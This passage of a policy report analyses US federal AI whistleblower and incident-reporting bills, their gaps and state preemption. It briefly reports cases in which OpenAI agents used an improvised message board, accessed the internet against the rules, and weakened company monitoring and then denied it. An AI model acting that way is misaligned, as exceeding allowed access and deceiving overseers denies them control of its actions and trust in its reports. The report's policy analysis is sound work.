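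Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Reuters did not name its sources, who may or may not have been employees.

If the journalists' sources were employees in California, they took a considerable risk, because the state's whistleblower laws do not cover disclosures to the press. Going to the attorney general would have been safer, but the state's view that the Hugging Face hack was not reportable would have made it harder for them to show reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law. Since 2 August, an employee in OpenAI's Dublin office would have had a clearer way to report, because she could have told the AI Office that she reasonably believed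 a report under Article 55 was late.

An internal warning might have made the most difference before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May, about six weeks earlier, one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. As with Palmen's memo, the people making the decisions lacked important facts that others in the organisation had. It is not public whether anyone on that team tried to raise the alarm.

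## Federal bills before the US Congress

Suppose a member of the OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May 2026 had warned a federal agency about it. Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether current law would protect an employee who gave such a warning. Several proposals in Congress would protect such employees or require companies to report incidents, but none had become law by 8 December 2026.

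| Proposal | Published | Main content | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 | Whistleblower protection | In a Senate committee |
| Grassley–Coons amendment to the 2027 defence bill | June 2026 | Nearly the same protection | Not confirmed in the negotiated bill |
| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Incident reports, audits, narrower whistleblower protection, preemption of some state laws | Discussion draft |
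| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Audits and transparency reports | Introduced in the House |

### What S. 1792 protects

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, which had taken no action on it by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460.

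The bill would apply well beyond AI companies. The Senate text defines an employer as anyone in a business of any size who pays a person for work. The misconduct reported can concern the use of AI as well as its development. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would therefore protect a loan officer who reports that her bank is using a scoring model unlawfully.

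A worker can report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means, even if nothing has been stolen yet. For example, an engineer could report that a frontier model's weights are stored on a badly secured server. California, by contrast, requires a company to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury.

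A whistleblower could also report an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It also includes a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. The engineer whose company skipped its biological-weapons tests would gain specific federal protection that she now lacks. She would need only a reasonable belief that her report described such a failure.

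The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act may cause trouble for whistleblowers. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, point out that no other federal whistleblower statute contains the phrase and that the bill does not define it. A worker would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and her employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. On a literal reading, a worker who has only just told her manager about a danger would also have no failure to report, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond.

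The phrase usefully separates a danger the company is already dealing with from one it is neglecting. But the bill could do this without making protection depend on the company's response, because an agency that receives a report about a well-handled danger can close the case.

The bill protects workers who report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the attorney general, members and committees of Congress, their supervisor, or colleagues who they reasonably believe can investigate or fix the problem. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding state regulators. The bill may already cover them, since it refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without requiring a federal one, but naming them explicitly would be safer.

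### Making a claim

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department under the rules that protect airline whistleblowers. The burden of proof would be the same as under California's SB 53.

The worker can sue in federal court and ask for a jury if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days and she did not cause the delay in bad faith. The bill includes a six-year limit for going to court, but the airline rules allow only 90 days for the first complaint. An engineer dismissed on 1 March 2027 would have to complain by 30 May, and could lose her claim if she relied on the six-year limit instead.

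The six-year limit is unclear. The bill bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker learned the relevant facts. Read literally, this wording bars a claim once either period has passed. Gitau and colleagues instead apply whichever deadline is later. The drafters probably intended that reading, because the bill also sets an absolute limit of ten years, which would be pointless if nobody could sue after six.

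A worker who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract can waive these rights, and an employer cannot force her into arbitration before she seeks relief. A confidentiality agreement would therefore not defeat her claim if her report was protected.

### Would a report of systematic bias qualify?

The data scientist whose hiring tool passes women at 60% of the men's rate would qualify for protection under S. 1792 if she reasonably believed that the tool violated Title VII, because Title VII is a federal law and the violation is connected with the use of AI. She would have a better claim than under Title VII because she would not have to prove that her report was the decisive reason for her dismissal, and the bill sets no cap on compensation. The bill protects anyone who provides information, so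 a bias auditor would have a good answer to the argument that reporting discrimination was just part of her job.

The bill does not protect an employee who reports bias that breaks only a state or local law. For example, an employee in New York City who reports that her employer never commissioned the required audit of its hiring tool would be reporting a breach of city law. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, but that wording would still leave out city laws unless Congress also mentioned local rules.

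Unfair rejection from a job would not usually count as a danger to public health or safety either. A hospital system that underestimates how ill Black patients are would count, because a biased score can delay their treatment. An analyst who reports the bias could rely on the danger to health even if she could not name a law that the hospital was breaking. But the analyst whose store uses facial recognition that wrongly flags Black customers as thieves would probably still have no protection unless she had evidence of intentional discrimination.

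S. 1792 would not require a company to report any of this.

### The amendment to the defence bill

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

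It is uncertain whether the amendment survived. The House and Senate each released a version of the defence bill on 8 December, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) says its text is based on a bill the committee approved on 16 June and one the House passed on 22 July, but does not mention a vote by the full Senate. Neither Grassley nor Coons sits on the committee, so if they were waiting for a vote on the Senate floor, the negotiators would have had to add the amendment themselves.

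Negotiators do add unrelated material to defense bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has divisions on water projects and forests, and another called "Other Matters". But no public report appears to confirm that either version protects AI whistleblowers. Even if one does, the protection would not become law until both chambers passed the same text and the president signed it. A worker deciding in December 2026 whether to report should not rely on it.

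### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in June 2026 as a discussion draft to gather comments before introducing a bill. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Trahan's office, presents the draft as a way to turn the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into a national standard.

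Under the draft, a frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The usual deadline would be 15 days, as in California, rather than 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois.

The draft's definition of an incident differs more from those in the state laws. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an incident would not have to cause actual harm, but the definition leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls. The theft of a model's weights could therefore be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face might also have been reportable, since California's objection was that the incident fell below its threshold. But the case of the OpenAI agent that weakened the company's monitoring and then denied it would fit the federal definition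 less easily than California's.

The draft would exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less, whereas California's duty to report has no revenue threshold.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that filed one report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court there treated the late report as a single violation. The Future of Privacy Forum nevertheless thinks the federal penalties may be less strict, because the state laws do not clearly limit the fine for a continuing violation to $1 million a day.

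The draft protects fewer kinds of whistleblower reports than S. 1792. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, explains that it covers reports of federal law violations but not reports of dangers that break no law. He considers this protection largely redundant because California, where most of the relevant employees work, already protects people who report violations. Trahan's office has signalled that it may strengthen this section.

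The Future of Privacy Forum describes the protection more narrowly, as covering employees of AI companies who report violations of "federal AI laws". If that is correct, the data scientist could not use it to report a breach of Title VII, which is not an AI law. The engineer with the unfinished tests might be protected because, as under SB 53, skipping tests that a large developer had promised would be a violation she could report.

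The FRONTIER Act is a separate bipartisan bill drawn from the draft. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill was introduced on 23 July and proposes audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. The House appears not to have voted on it, and it may not keep the draft's whistleblower section.

### Should Congress trade protection for preemption?

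In exchange for these federal rules, the Great American AI Act would preempt some state laws for three years. Earlier attempts at preemption failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The defence bill agreed that December also left out preemption, according to Fox News' *Congress unveils 900B defense bill targeting China tech bans investment crackdown*.

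Trahan's office argues that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards for frontier AI belong at the federal level. State attorneys general could still enforce the national rules and request confidential material collected under them, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". The office also proposes raising the Commerce Department centre's annual funding from $15 million to $100 million. The three-year limit would force Congress to revisit preemption.

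Bullock also argues for federal rules on practical grounds. The Illinois law lets AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete for work by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and remove those who approve everything. It could also require better safety frameworks than the brief, general one that xAI publishes to comply with California's law. But Bullock would vote against the draft as written because he thinks it would preempt too much state law.

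The dispute is over the meaning of "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". No existing federal statute uses this test. Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice, and cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law prevented California from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the sales ban too, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate. Similarly, a state rule about chatbots on sale might count as regulating development if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

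Trahan's office says the draft would preserve civil rights laws and laws on how people use AI after its release. Rejected applicants could therefore still sue over a biased hiring tool. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's new law on automated decisions. A court might keep that law's requirement that employers explain a rejection but strike down some of the developer's duties.

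A coalition of whistleblower groups supports S. 1792 but would not accept preemption of state AI laws in return for it. In Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), ten organisations and seven individuals, including Daniel Kokotajlo, argue to congressional leaders that these laws define much of what workers can report. They say preemption would leave whistleblowers with "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist", and that reports would lead to enforcement less often. They also fear that whistleblowers would lose California's protection for reporting catastrophic risks even when no law has been broken.

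The letter came out six months before the Great American AI Act. Its signatories complained that the supporters of preemption were offering no strong federal rules in return, but the draft Act does offer some. Under it, a worker who reported that her company had broken its safety framework would still be reporting a violation, but of federal rather than state law.

The complaint remains valid where the draft would replace a state duty with voluntary guidance. California requires large AI services to mark the images, audio and video they generate. Trahan's office says the draft would preempt part of that law and have a federal agency develop voluntary standards instead. An engineer who reported that her company had left out the marks could then lose protection, because she would no longer be reporting a violation.

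The draft is less certain to preempt California's whistleblower provisions. A ban on dismissing someone for a report regulates employment, and the draft defines development as work on a model before its release, such as training and testing. But Trahan's office includes whistleblower protection among the state standards that the draft would "federalize". If that meant replacing California's provisions, a safety researcher there could lose her right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law and gain little from the federal section. A researcher in New York would be better off, because that state's whistleblower law applies to all employers and should remain in force.

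The coalition's arguments do not support refusing every trade. Bullock would accept a bill that preempted only the state frontier laws and replaced them with strong federal ones. If such a bill also included S. 1792's protection for reports of danger, many workers would gain, because most state laws protect only reports of violations. But the draft as released would leave a Californian safety researcher worse off.

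### What supporters of stronger protection want

Even supporters of S. 1792 think it leaves some pressures on AI workers in place, most obviously their equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. For a year out of work, double back pay would be about $1.1 million if a court counted the equity and about $480,000 to $620,000 if it did not. Past decisions conflict on whether to count it. Congress could settle this by adding one sentence to the bill, and could add another that expressly makes cancelling a whistleblower's equity a form of retaliation.

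The bill also does too little for outside testers. An employee of an independent testing group would have a claim if her employer dismissed her for making a report. But she would probably have no claim against the AI company whose model she was testing if it closed her account, because that company does not pay her. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Researchers who probe public models without an agreement would still have no protection.

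A worker on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Under the bill, she must wait 180 days before suing. Withdrawing her sponsorship might already count as retaliation, but winning a retaliation claim a year later would not let her stay in the meantime. Gitau and colleagues propose work authorisation and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending.

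They would also let courts order early relief for a dismissed worker. The airline rules already allow the Labor Department to order reinstatement before a full hearing if it finds reasonable cause, so this gap is smaller than they suggest. The department could still take months to make that finding.

The bill does not penalise a company for asking staff to sign a confidentiality agreement that appears to forbid protected reports. Gitau and colleagues propose a ban like the SEC's, which would apply even before anyone reports. They also propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation, and prison terms for individuals who retaliate knowingly and wilfully. A company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined up to $50 million for each violation. That would deter retaliation, but it could be disproportionate when a manager has withheld one bonus.

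### Objections to broader protection

An employer could object that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for a technology whose risks experts dispute. Courts have already interpreted the phrase in cases about government employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, when it might occur and how serious it would be, after a police chief had warned that staff shortages endangered the public. These factors would help a court reject a general fear that AI will end badly. They are harder to apply to a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm would be enormous but nobody can say how likely it is or when it would happen. Some uncertainty is unavoidable in a law that covers new dangers, but deleting "failure to appropriately respond" would at least avoid adding to it.

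The risk of leaks is small under S. 1792 as written, because it does not protect disclosures to the press, though a member of Congress might still publish what a worker sends. The worker also faces a risk, because the bill protects only a "lawful act". Federal trade-secret immunity covers reports of suspected violations of law. If she sends an agency technical details about a danger that breaks no law, her employer could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and that the bill does not protect it. Congress could solve this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of danger.

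The objection is stronger against protecting disclosures to the public. Gitau and colleagues would allow public disclosure when official channels have failed, when using those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Their proposal excludes classified information but not trade secrets or instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. A safer rule would let a worker describe the danger publicly but share such details only with the authorities.

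Broader protection could also encourage misuse in ordinary employment disputes. An employee who expects to lose her job might send a weak report about AI and then claim retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose presuming retaliation whenever the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, which would make this tactic more attractive. A claim based on an invented danger would fail because the employee must reasonably believe what she reports, and an employer with earlier records of poor performance could rebut the presumption. But under the airline rules, the Labor Department can order a worker to pay at most $1,000 of the employer's legal fees for a frivolous complaint, which does little to discourage such complaints.

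The bill covers every federal violation connected with AI, which makes the problem worse. If payroll software that uses AI underpays overtime, an employee who complains could claim to be an AI whistleblower and seek double back pay, while a colleague with the same complaint about a spreadsheet could not. As employers use AI for more of their work, many ordinary disputes could qualify. The bill excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, but that may not cover specialised payroll software. Congress could limit this part of the bill to violations in which the AI system contributed to the harm, though that would still include the payroll error. Accepting some of these claims would do less damage than narrowing the protection for reports of danger, because no other federal law protects most private-sector workers who make such reports.
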